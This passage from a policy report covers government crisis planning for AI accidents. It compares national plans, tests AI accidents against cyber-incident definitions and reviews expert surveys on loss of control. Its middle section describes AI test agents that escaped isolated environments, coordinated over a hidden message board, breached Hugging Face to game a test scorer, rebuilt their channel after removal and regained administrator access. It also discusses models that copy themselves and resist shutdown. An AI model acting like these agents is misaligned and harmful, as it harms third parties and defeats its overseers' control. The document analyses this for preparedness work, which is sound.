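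CNAS proposes a federal definition of an AI incident that would distinguish between attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures or misuse that endanger infrastructure or national security. This definition would give the benefits agency a reason to keep using the playbook, but officials would still need to write the steps for responding to an accident.

The Action Plan's other task is for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Industries use such centres to exchange warnings about cyber threats with each other and the government. The Action Plan describes the new centre as a service for critical infrastructure sectors. CNAS wants it to include AI companies too, because they may notice a problem first and often have little experience dealing with the government. Companies also want to know that regulators and courts will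 not use what they share against them. One of the laws that gave them this protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November.

The federal government has at least rehearsed for an AI incident. In June 2024, a year before the Action Plan, CISA's partnership with industry held a tabletop exercise on AI. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK sent observers. CISA used this exercise and another in September to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which advises companies on voluntarily sharing information with the agency. It published the playbook in January 2025, before either of the Chinese documents, so if voluntary guidance for companies counts as a national plan, the US had one before China. The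 American playbook is narrower, however, because it is meant for sharing information about cyber security incidents, whereas China's guide also covers containment and recovery.

CNAS found a larger gap in how the United States investigates incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board used to investigate major cyber incidents and publish its findings. After Chinese hackers got into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, Microsoft misidentified the cause in a blog post, and the board later concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate. But the board's members worked part-time and could not compel companies to give evidence, and it completed only three major investigations. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025 and promised to reconstitute it later. CNAS proposes an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to demand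 information. Companies would get some protection from liability in return.

This proposal may help more with accidents than with attacks, because a company can present itself as the victim of an attack, but after an accident it may have to admit that its own product or testing failed. An independent board could also tell other developers how to avoid the same failure, which a single company has little commercial reason to do.

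The federal government also lacks a clear lead body for AI risks. CNAS recommends giving CAISI this role and estimates that a staff of 100 would cost $34.2 million, a small sum by federal standards. Agencies would then have one place to call for technical advice. It would still be unclear who commands the response, because CAISI is strongest at evaluating models and lacks CISA's experience with infrastructure and the FBI's powers.

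The CNAS report of November 2025 treated the updated playbooks and the new information centre as future work. Agencies may have made progress on both since then. After New York passed its law on reporting AI incidents in December 2025, The Future Society still found no federal plan for what to do when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The revised National Cyber Incident Response Plan was still a draft in late 2026. American officials have plenty of experience with cyber incidents and some practice with AI ones, but their written plans have not kept up.

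### What AI companies are planning

Companies have also been preparing for a disaster, though largely for its political consequences. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, but they also considered agents escaping from a company's test environment. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. These expectations are informed guesses by people who know the systems well.

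The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to influence how politicians would legislate after a disaster. OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and do not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Governments would gain more from the joint exercises that supporters of a dedicated plan have proposed, because a company that has prepared only its message to Congress could do little to help a hospital in the first hours of an accident.

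### The three countries compared

The comparison below covers AI accidents and the cyber arrangements that governments would probably use for them.

| | China | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | National Emergency Response Plan (February 2025) and TC260 guide (September 2025) | Announcement of work on AI-agent incidents (October 2026) | AI Action Plan (July 2025), CISA playbooks and a draft revision of the national cyber plan |
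| Legal force | Officials can face discipline for neglecting the plan's duties; the guide is not a law but supports a binding regulation | None from the announcement itself; ministers are considering changes to a cyber security bill | The Action Plan directs federal agencies; CISA's AI playbook is voluntary for companies |
| Lead body | None named for AI; the cyberspace office leads on cyber, data and information security | None named for AI accidents; the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider policy work | None named for AI accidents; the FBI and CISA divide the work in cyber incidents |
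| Severity levels | Four in the plan and four in the guide | None announced for AI incidents | Six, for cyber incidents |
| Known exercises | Plan requires regular drills; no AI drill confirmed | Observed the American exercise of June 2024; no British AI exercise confirmed | CISA exercises in June and September 2024 |

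## Do AI accidents need different handling from cyber incidents?

If an AI accident happened now, most governments would probably use their cyber plans. Australia's crisis framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. An event affects confidentiality if someone sees data they have no right to see, integrity if something alters data or software without permission, and availability if people cannot use a system when they need it.

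Grundy and Sadler argue in The Strategist that AI incidents do not fit the definition of a cyber incident. When a chatbot guides someone through making a biological weapon, no data leaks and every computer works as it should. When a model evades its operators and copies itself, they write, the harm comes from its autonomous behaviour, not from a compromised system. They expect officials who treat such events as cyber incidents to be unsure who is leading and to call the wrong people.

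Defenders of existing arrangements can argue that most AI accidents would look like outages, lost data or intrusions, which cyber teams routinely handle. David Weston, Microsoft's head of agentic security, said in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that the response to a break-in by AI agents still comes down to basic security practices. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who specialises in data and cyber security, advises companies to add an AI procedure to their existing plan rather than write a standalone AI playbook, because AI incidents often overlap with cyber and privacy incidents and a separate process could confuse people.

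Grundy and Sadler's weapons example is misuse, but some accidents also fall outside the definition. The medical chatbot described earlier, which recommended the wrong dose, would harm patients without breaching anything. A cyber plan would be of little use in that case, though a health plan might help. The disagreement is harder to settle when an accident does damage data or networks.

### Sorting four cases

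The table applies the Australian definition to four kinds of accident. The last two columns are estimates, because ministers might wait until an accident happens to decide who leads the response.

| Case | Does the cyber definition apply? | Likely lead in Australia | Expertise a cyber team may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update crashes millions of computers | Yes, systems become unavailable | Cyber security minister, or the minister for the worst-hit sector | Very little |
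| An agent deletes an organisation's records | Yes, data is lost | The organisation itself, or the cyber security minister if many are affected | People who can reconstruct what the agent was told and did |
| Agents break into another organisation | Yes, they see or change data without permission | Cyber security minister | Developer's staff who can recognise and stop the agents |
| A model copies itself and resists shutdown | Depends on how it obtains computers | Cyber security minister, or the emergency management minister if officials call it a novel hazard | Specialists in the model's behaviour, and cloud companies that can find the copies |

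The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is a real precedent for the faulty update, although AI did not cause it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but this did not fix most of the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

Even this case shows some confusion about what a cyber incident is. The outage plainly affected availability, but Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator said that day that nothing suggested a cyber security incident, evidently meaning an attack. Staff following a playbook written for attacks would look for an intruder, and might cut off the security company whose instructions they needed.

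The deleted records resemble the earlier example of a benefits agency whose agent removes thousands of files while looking for duplicates. Cyber staff know how to recover lost data from backups, but they would normally look for a stolen password, and the agent used a valid account. Changing the password doesn't help if the agency then gives the agent the new one, and if staff restore the files while the agent is still running, it may delete them again. Hengesbaugh also warns that some evidence is short-lived, including the agent's instructions, its memory and the record of the tools it used. Wiping and restarting the machine, which is sensible after many attacks, could destroy the only record of what went wrong.

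Grundy and Sadler are only partly right about the model that copies itself. If it takes over other people's computers, it has compromised them, and if it copies itself out of its developer's network, the developer has lost control of confidential data. Both are cyber incidents. But the definition does not cover a model that anyone may download and that rents computers with money it has earned or been given. Every machine would be working properly and the bills would be paid, so a cyber team could look for a break-in and find none while the copies kept operating.

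No such event is publicly known to have gone out of control. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of an assessment by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but could not have made them robust against people actively trying to shut them down. METR made that assessment before agents broke into another organisation in the summer of 2026.

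### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and had run the agents on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released, played a smaller part.

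According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training needed a missing file and left a note for other agents in a software store they all shared. Other agents replied, and the store became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet, and at about that time an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

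On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store and it went down. OpenAI took the store offline the next day, fixed the flaws it had found and later rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had built a new board using a different method.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, is the main outside account of what happened next. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests, though METR's president later told the Senate there were about 10,000. Roughly 1,200 agents found the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

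The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) confirmed with the company that, on the way, an agent had broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider.

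The agents' aim was oddly narrow. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

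OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR based its inference on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. It had to analyse most of the transcripts with AI tools, which it says are often unreliable. It had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The agents' exact motive is therefore less certain than the sequence of events. But the accounts agree that no person told the agents to attack anyone, which makes the break-in an AI accident as well as a cyber incident. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an international database, also lists the break-in as an AI incident.

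Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and left without taking part. One other agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its assigned task, but when another agent posted "GO", it took this as authorisation and continued.

A second episode took place on OpenAI's own computers. Between 13 and 19 July, agents got back into the company's research network and gained administrator access to a group of servers. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the software store. OpenAI says this episode did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. The episode did set off the alert that finally led the company to stop the tests.

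### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. The company did not know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that someone had notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

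OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's security alert came two days later. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and called again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation turned up the address of OpenAI's software store. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible. It shut down most of the research model's family by 23 July and found one remaining version on 29 July.

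Federal officials responded quietly at first. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the incident. Most later responses were investigations. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked for information, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The European Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies after this and other hacking incidents (Borak, 2026, for MLex). In September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Republican Josh Hawley was leading a Senate investigation.

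California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. An OpenAI spokesperson said the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).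 No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The legal basis of the case matters because hacking law usually assumes a human hacker. According to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), the main US hacking statute requires specific intent to enter a computer without permission, and in many of the year's incidents no human had asked for that. Bonta relies instead on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, had filed its own suit in September under California's computer-access law. OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

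Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours using existing law, told the House hearing that such incidents "trace back to human decisions". People designed the test environment, set the objectives and supervised the runs, so a court can ask whether they took reasonable care. This is a good argument about liability, but responders in an emergency have to deal with what the agents are doing, and knowing that someone made a poor decision earlier is little help with that.

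### What a crisis plan would have changed

The best chances to prevent the attack came inside OpenAI, on 27 June and 5 July, before any government could have known there was an emergency. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts from its monitoring of agents' reasoning, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have warned its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A government plan could have encouraged such measures beforehand but could not have replaced them.

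An AI crisis plan would also have done little for Hugging Face during the attack itself. The company closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt damaged machines without knowing who was behind the intrusion. This is the best evidence for the view that existing cyber arrangements can handle AI accidents.

A plan might have made a difference between about 14 and 19 July. Hugging Face knew it was dealing with AI agents, and law enforcement had its report. An official with a list of duty engineers could have phoned the few companies with models this capable and asked each to check whether the agents were theirs. OpenAI's address was in the evidence, so the search might have been short. If OpenAI had stopped its tests on 16 July, the agents would not have gained administrator access to its servers on the 19th. This would have saved several days, but only if the official had thought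 to ask AI developers as well as look for criminals.

The plan could also have helped with the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it had to use an open model on its own computers. After the two companies had made contact, OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its cyber tools. Officials could arrange such access in advance for organisations that may need it, and appoint someone to trace other victims. OpenAI eventually found, and disclosed on 28 July, that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

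All this assumes that officials would have activated the plan. Like Australia's Medicare breach, the break-in did little visible damage, so they might have treated it as minor. A trigger such as "an autonomous AI system of unknown origin has broken into a company" would have justified phone calls without committing ministers to drastic action.

Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos asked the Senate in September for a clearer federal point of contact for operators during attacks. A water company with a rogue AI agent on its network would need that contact whether or not there is a separate AI plan.

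### Which features are new

The repairs in these cases are familiar, and so is most of the damage. Computers crash, records disappear and private data leaks. AI accidents might need different handling because of their speed, their spread, a cause that remains active and dependence on the developer, though each of these has some precedent in ordinary cyber incidents.

The speed of AI accidents is new mainly for intrusions. Sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI's agents did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of machines in even less time, with no AI involved. The slowest part of the Hugging Face incident was the human response. OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, which left two months in which somebody could have intervened. Faster agents make such delays more harmful, but a plan that assumed every AI accident would be over in minutes would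 have made no use of those two months.

The CrowdStrike outage also shows that identical software can fail in many places at once. Copies of an AI model can fail together too, and they can cooperate. At Hugging Face, hundreds of copies shared discoveries and divided up the work, and agents running on another model later used what they left behind. Responders who find one misbehaving agent therefore need to ask immediately where the other agents are and what they can pass on.

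The most important difference between AI accidents and other accidents is that the cause keeps acting. OpenAI's agents, for example, rebuilt their message board within two days of the repairs that removed it. Cyber teams expect this from human intruders, so many of their habits would carry over, such as watching for a return after the first clean-up. But they also expect an intruder to want money, secrets or disruption. These agents were trying to pass a test, so an investigator would have learned very little by asking who stood to gain.

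Dependence on the developer is partly new. CrowdStrike's customers also needed the company's help, but they knew whose product had failed. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were in its systems, and OpenAI did not know its agents were there. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop them at the source.

Cyber teams have long dealt with both unintended faults and opponents who adapt. An AI agent can present both problems in the same event, and the usual responses then conflict. After an accident, engineers try to restore systems quickly, as OpenAI did on 7 July. After an attack, they first make sure that the intruder has gone. When an agent misbehaves, it is safer to confirm that the agent no longer has access before restoring systems, even if everyone is certain that nobody meant any harm.

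This favours adding an AI procedure to the cyber plan for the first three cases in the table. Responders would ask whether an agent is involved and whose it is, preserve its records, and keep it stopped until the developer can explain what it did. The case for a plan outside cyber security rests on accidents that the definition doesn't cover, such as dangerous medical advice or a model that pays for its own computers. A health ministry already has people who can deal with the medical advice. For the self-funding model, Australia's framework has only the entry for novel hazards, which has no plan attached.

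## Can the likelihood and severity of AI accidents be estimated?

How much a government should spend on preparing for AI accidents depends on how likely they are and how much harm they would do. Officials cannot estimate either from past disasters, because as far as anyone knows no AI accident has killed hundreds of people, so researchers have surveyed specialists instead. Three surveys came out between August 2025 and September 2026. All three produced high estimates, but they covered different events and used different thresholds for a catastrophe.

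### The Australian stress test

The *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, which Good Ancestors published in August 2025, is the survey closest to what a risk register needs. It drew on 64 experts from universities, law firms and AI laboratories. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until officials worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) presents the Stress Test as an answer to that question.

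Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cyber security, reports experts' assessments of five threats. For each threat, the experts judged whether the Australian government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

Three of the threats are accidents:

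- An unreliable agent tries to do what its user wants and fails, for example by reporting security tests that it never ran.
- An unauthorised agent competently does something its user did not want, such as breaking into a confidential database to finish a piece of market research.
- Loss of control, in this survey, comes about when a model copies itself, improves itself or gets around the measures meant to contain it.

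The other two threats mainly involve misuse. In one, people remove the safeguards from an openly released model. In the other, AI models give people access to dangerous capabilities, such as the knowledge to build a biological weapon.

| Threat | Thought at least moderate harm likely (55% chance or more) | Expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in damage, if harm occurred | Expected more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage, if harm occurred | Called current measures inadequate |
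|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | – | 78% |
| Unauthorised agents | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |
| Misuse of open models | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |

Summaries of the survey appear to differ on which threat ranked first. The submission lists unreliable agents and the misuse of open models as the most likely threats, and loss of control as the most severe. But in The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), members of the same team wrote that the experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. The article gives this threat a likelihood of 40–50% and a toll of 201 to 1,000 deaths, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage.

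These rankings are compatible because a threat can be the top priority without being either the most likely or the most severe. Suppose access to dangerous capabilities has a 45% chance of killing 450 people, which gives about 200 expected deaths. Loss of control, at 15%, would have more expected deaths if the typical accident killed more than about 1,350 people. The survey's highest severity level starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit, so the answers cannot be used to determine which threat is worse.

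The survey's severity labels can also mislead. Its scale is based on the British one, but only "catastrophic" means the same in both. The survey's "moderate" level starts at nine deaths, which is "limited" in the 2026 UK guide, and its "significant" level starts at 41 deaths, which is "moderate" in the guide. An accident that hurt no one could reach the survey's moderate level if it cost A$20 million.

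It is also unclear whether the experts were picturing single events, because both summaries describe some of the harm as annual. If an unreliable medical agent made small errors in hundreds of clinics, it could kill nine people in a year without causing an emergency at any one clinic. Emergency planners would have no event to respond to, and a British official would probably class the problem as a chronic risk.

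The high share of experts who called current measures inadequate shows that very few trusted Australia's arrangements in mid-2025, before the government published its National AI Plan or opened its AI Safety Institute. That share is little help in estimating how likely an accident is.

### Loss of control on the British risk matrix

The Strategist reports that the experts gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of causing at least moderate harm within five years. Their median severity rating was catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or more than A$20 billion in damage. The article concludes that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. In the UK's 2023 register, a pandemic has a 5% to 25% chance within five years and a catastrophic impact, so the experts' estimate for loss of control would fall in the same box of the risk matrix.

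That point overstates the chance of a catastrophe, because the two answers describe different things. The likelihood includes every loss of control that does at least moderate harm, even one that kills nine people. The severity is what the experts expected if harm occurred. To get the chance of a catastrophe, the two have to be combined:

chance of catastrophe = chance of at least moderate harm × chance that the harm is catastrophic, if it occurs

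The experts chose a level of severity but did not estimate its probability. Of the 54% who chose "catastrophic", some may have thought that outcome nearly certain, while others may have meant only that it was the most plausible. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Share of harmful losses of control that turn out catastrophic | Chance of a catastrophe within five years | UK likelihood score |
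|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10–20% | 4 |
| 54% | 5–11% | 4 |
| 20% | 2–4% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.5–1% | 2 |

Plotting "10–20%, catastrophic" assumes, as the first row does, that loss of control never causes only moderate harm. About a quarter of the experts disagreed, expecting fewer than 41 deaths and less than A$200 million in damage. The second row treats the share of experts as a probability, which is crude but gives a reasonable upper figure. The answers therefore support a range of very roughly 1% to 10%. On the British matrix, a catastrophic loss of control would then fall either in the same box as a pandemic or one step lower in likelihood.

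Combining medians can mislead in another way. Suppose three experts put the chance of harm at 5%, 15% and 60%. The first two are sure it would be catastrophic, and the third is sure it would be moderate. The median likelihood is 15% and the median severity is catastrophic, which together suggest a 15% chance of catastrophe. But the experts' answers imply that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, 15% and zero, so the median is 5%. A better survey would ask each expert directly for the chance of a catastrophe.

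Even if loss of control belongs in the same box of the risk matrix as a pandemic, the two may not be equally bad. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about 200 times the number needed for the top impact score, but an AI accident that killed 1,500 people would get the same score.

The figures for more ordinary accidents need less correction, because the likelihood and severity describe roughly the same events. Most experts thought unreliable agents likely to cause at least moderate harm, and slightly more than half expected that harm to stay below 41 deaths and A$200 million. On the British matrix, unreliable agents would get the highest likelihood score, 5, and an impact score of about 2. Unauthorised agents would probably get the same scores. If officials trusted this survey, they would have reason to write two entries, one for frequent accidents with limited effects and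 another for a rare catastrophe.

The article's comparisons between AI misuse and other attacks need a different correction, because the UK scores the likelihood of attacks over two years and the survey asked about five years. If the risk is constant, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two. That would move access to dangerous capabilities from the top likelihood band to the one below.

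### The Delphi study

A much larger survey, run as a Delphi study, did ask directly about the chance of a catastrophe. In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, members see each other's answers and reasons anonymously and can revise their own. The method is meant to remove disagreements caused by misunderstanding a question and to keep members from following the most senior person.

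*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey on 24 kinds of AI risk, run between September and November 2025 by a core team from the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each risk. An expert could, for example, give minor harm 60 points and a catastrophe 5.

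On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. They gave the highest chance, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When they assumed instead that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance on average, and five of them more than 10%.

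Few of these figures are about accidents alone. The dangerous capabilities category includes deliberate misuse as well as unintended failures. The most relevant category is AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of its designers or users, which the experts put at about 17%, or 9% with the extra efforts. Some of the other 18 risks, such as the concentration of power and environmental harm from data centres, are slow changes that a crisis plan could do little about.

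The percentages also cannot be added up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the same event could count under several headings, for example if a misaligned AI system used its dangerous capabilities to attack a power grid. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the combined chance and that the outcomes are probably connected.

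This study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The death threshold is about a thousand times higher than in the Stress Test, but the financial threshold is only about eight times higher. Experts who focused mainly on financial losses could therefore give a high estimate without expecting many deaths. The financial threshold was US$10 billion in pilot tests, but the researchers raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

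MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. The full paper cites American dam safety guidelines to support a similar claim. But engineers can inspect a dam and compare it with others that have failed, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts' concern is a good reason to investigate the risk, but a regulator should not treat their 10% as a measured probability.

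### The survey of American officials

The third survey asked people who might have to respond to an AI accident. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, including at the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House.

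The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%. The institute's press release says instead that 33% of respondents expected this, which is a different claim. Respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, though 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

If the risk were the same every year, a 33% chance over ten years would be about 18% over five, and the middle half of estimates would run from 8% to 50%. The 18% figure looks close to the Stress Test's 10–20%, but the American question did not require any harm to occur. The risk also may not be constant. Most respondents expected AI with general, human-like abilities by about 2032, so they may have placed more of the danger in the later years.

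Respondents also distinguished between losing control of AI and suffering a catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) explains that the survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, and that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing one by 2050. The majority must have put the chance below 5%, even though the respondents' median estimate of the chance of losing control within ten years was 33%. Evidently many expected that people would regain control, or that the system would do far less damage. A register entry based on the 33% estimate would need to specify what the uncontrolled system does.

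### How far to trust the estimates

Critics can object that all three surveys mostly asked people who already worried about AI. Good Ancestors lists Sadler and Grundy, who campaign for an AI crisis plan, among the Stress Test's authors. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it is safe, supported the survey of officials. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and asked them to suggest others, which they acknowledge may have favoured people with a particular interest in AI risk.

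The surveys are not fully independent either. The paper by Saeri and colleagues lists Sadler and Tkeshelashvili among its many authors, a large number of whom also served on the panel. The similarity of the three results is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had produced them.

Specialists also tend to give higher chances of extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 in earlier forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say that their own results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". A factor of ten is a big difference for a risk register, because a 10% chance scores 4 on the British scale and a 1% chance is on the border between 2 and 3.

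This bias does not make the specialists wrong, since they may also notice dangers before anyone else. Recent events might have raised their estimates. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey of officials closed on 15 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents the next day.

The lack of past disasters is a harder problem than bias. No catastrophic AI accident has happened in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe would occur about 84% of the time if the chance of one were 20% in every five years, and about 99% of the time if it were 1%. The record fits both figures almost equally well, and AI has changed so much since 2022 that the early years may not be a good guide.

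Near misses, such as the more than 80 testing incidents in California's complaint against OpenAI, provide more data. If one in 1,000 such incidents led to a serious accident, the combined risk from 80 of them would be about 8%, but at one in 100,000 it would be 0.08%. Nobody yet knows which rate is closer to the truth, but consistent reports of how far each incident went and what stopped it would narrow the range.

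Vague scenarios add to the uncertainty. In the Stress Test, loss of control could mean an agent that gets out of a test environment for an afternoon, or a system that improves itself until nobody understands it. This may be why 54% of the experts expected a catastrophe while about a quarter expected much milder harm. More information about AI might not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups may have been thinking of different accidents.

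Medians hide disagreement among respondents. The officials' 33% poorly describes a group whose answers clustered at both extremes. In the Stress Test, the median chance of harm from loss of control was no more than 20%, but nearly one expert in five put it at 55% or higher. The Delphi panel also disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a confidence interval of about 17% to 26%, but that shows only how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion. With more experts, the interval would shrink even if none of them knew any more about AI.

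Supporters of these estimates reply, reasonably, that governments already score rare events by judgement. The British register includes nuclear miscalculation, although no country has started a nuclear war by mistake. Its published likelihood for digital resilience failure covers a wider range than the 1% to 10% suggested above for a catastrophic loss of control. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to leave AI accidents out of a risk register.

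But British officials score specific scenarios, whereas the surveys asked for estimates for broad categories. Officials could use the Stress Test as a starting point, but they would have to describe one accident, ask AI specialists and experienced forecasters how likely it is, and publish the spread of answers. Their estimates would probably be lower than the survey's figure, because any one scenario is less likely than the whole category.

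### Planning by vulnerability

Governments can do some planning without knowing how likely an accident is, by finding out which services would suffer most if their AI systems failed. Saeri and colleagues divide vulnerability into exposure, which is how much an organisation depends on AI, and sensitivity, which is how badly a failure would hurt it. They point out that disagreements about vulnerability are largely factual, so better evidence could settle them. For example, an official can find out what a water company's AI agent controls by visiting the company, whereas nobody can observe the chance of a catastrophe in 2030.

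The panel rated information services, national security and finance as the most vulnerable sectors. Health care also scored high for overreliance on AI and unsafe use. These ratings could help officials decide where to look first, but they are too broad for a plan, since one hospital may use AI only to book appointments while another uses it to check drug doses. The invented examples below show the kind of detail officials would need.

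| Service | What its AI agent does | How long staff can manage without it | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water company | Sets the dose of chlorine | 6 hours | Tap water becomes unsafe |
| Hospital pharmacy | Checks prescriptions for errors | 2 days | Tired staff miss dangerous doses |
| Council housing office | Answers tenants' questions | 2 weeks | Repairs take longer |

The water company should get help first, whether its AI agent has a 2% or a 20% chance of failing. The table also assumes that staff notice the failure, so officials should ask how quickly each organisation would notice one.

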